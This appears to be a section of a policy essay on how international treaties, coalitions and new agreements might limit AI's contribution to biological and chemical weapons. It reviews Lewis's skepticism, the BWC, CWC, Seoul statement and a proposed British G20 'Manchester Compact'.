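In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, Lewis (2026) calls demands for an international agreement on this subject "disconnected from reality". Lewis argues that a deal needs a shared sense of danger, agreement that the danger requires action, and few participants. The Cuban Missile Crisis convinced American and Soviet leaders of the danger and the need to act, but nothing comparable has happened with AI. China seems to believe it can manage the risks without pausing, and might join talks mainly to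 slow the United States. Lewis also argues that the UN has too many members to begin the discussion, and that including company leaders as equals would turn it into a seminar.

Lewis is persuasive about the present mood, but the BWC is a counterexample to the claim about shared danger. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and governments agreed on the treaty by 1972 without a biological near-disaster to frighten them. But agreement was possible partly because they left out inspections, so the example is better evidence that governments can agree to a simple ban than to a verified one.

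Baker and colleagues had already answered differently, arguing that political conditions can change suddenly. They cite the missile crisis too, along with the rapid cooperation after the attacks of September 2001. If an AI-assisted attack had a similar effect, governments would want verification methods that engineers had already tested. This is a good reason to pay for research now, even if Lewis is right that no government would sign today. Scher and Thiergart go further and suggest that strong verification could itself help bring about agreements.

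Lewis also doubts that AI changes much, because biological weapons are hard to use and may infect the attacker. Lewis says nobody has used one apart from the salad-bar attack in Oregon and an attack in a "subway car". That leaves out the American anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's biological attacks in China, and the best-known subway attack used sarin, a chemical weapon. The risk of infecting themselves may still deter armies, but it is less likely to deter a cult that expects the world to end.

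The CWC offers a middle course for involving companies. Chemical firms advised governments and took part in trial inspections before the treaty was finished, though they did not negotiate as equals. AI companies would have to do something similar, because they own the models and data centres that inspectors would examine. Lewis's practical question is what governments should add to existing agreements such as the BWC, which is closer to adaptation than the dismissal of new treaties might suggest.

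### Two sets of officials

Any of these courses would need people who understand both weapons treaties and AI, but governments usually handle the two subjects separately. Foreign and defence ministries send delegates to the BWC and the OPCW, while technology ministries handle AI summits, which company executives often attend. The AI institutes collect some of the best evidence on whether models can help to make weapons, but no treaty gives them a formal way to pass it to the BWC or the OPCW.

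In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military matters. The panel could probably consider a chatbot that helps a terrorist grow a pathogen, but a state weapons laboratory's use of the same chatbot seems to fall outside its remit. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

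| Process | Does it mention biological or chemical weapons? | What it commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement on AI, 2024 | Yes, both, along with the BWC, the CWC and Resolution 1540 | An intention to define when AI risks become severe; not legally binding |
| UN scientific panel | Not in its mandate | Its 40 experts must report every year; governments need not act |
| UN global dialogue | Not in its mandate | Meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 |
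| Security Council debates, 2023 to 2025 | Yes, in speeches | Nothing; the debates produced no resolution |
| Manchester Compact | No, only "bad actors" | Nothing yet |

The Seoul statement came closest to joining the two subjects. In it, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that a model able to help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons could pose a severe risk. China attended the summit but did not sign. The signatories hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit did not adopt any.

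Britain is now seeking an international agreement on AI through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact": humans can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good and is kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants this agreement before it writes its own AI law.

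The G20 includes China, Russia and India as well as the United States, so it could reach countries that the Australia Group and the AI institutes do not. Its declarations are not legally binding and need every member's agreement. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable.

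Britain could make the compact more useful by adding a sentence saying that developers will test whether powerful models can help with biological and chemical weapons, and that national institutes will share a summary of the results with the OPCW and the BWC's future science body. The institutes already do some of the testing, and a summary need not reveal how to misuse a model. Giordano's proposed standing forum linked to the BWC, with companies, funders and journals as members, would let the same people meet between summits, and neither step would need a new treaty.

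### How the courses compare

| | Adapting the treaties | Smaller coalitions | New agreements on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks or months in the Security Council after a shock; years under the BWC | Months for a standard; a year or more for new export controls | Probably five to ten years if they rely on new chip technology |
| Coverage | Nearly all states, but few rules that mention AI | Most Western suppliers; China and Russia largely absent | Possibly all the leading AI states; many biological models too small to notice |
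| Enforceability | Inspections for chemicals, none for biology; national law for individuals | National export law; otherwise voluntary | Unproven; visits and whistleblowers first, hardware later |
| Political feasibility | Fair for small steps, poor for anything a major power dislikes | Good among members, with growing resentment outside | Poor in 2026, though a crisis could change that quickly |

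These estimates are rough, and the two on new agreements are the least certain. Even so, the coalitions look like the best place to start, because they can write rules on DNA screening and design software while the BWC's parties are still arguing about procedure. Their rules will matter more if other countries adopt them, as has happened with the Australia Group's lists. Brockmann notes that states such as Singapore and the Philippines use the lists without belonging to the group.

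The Security Council or the BWC's parties could later turn a tested standard into a general duty. Countries that didn't help write it would have reason to object, as several did to Resolution 1540. Coalitions should therefore invite outsiders in at the drafting stage, when doing so takes little effort. China would more readily accept a screening standard that Chinese DNA companies had helped write through IBBIS than one issued as an Australia Group list.
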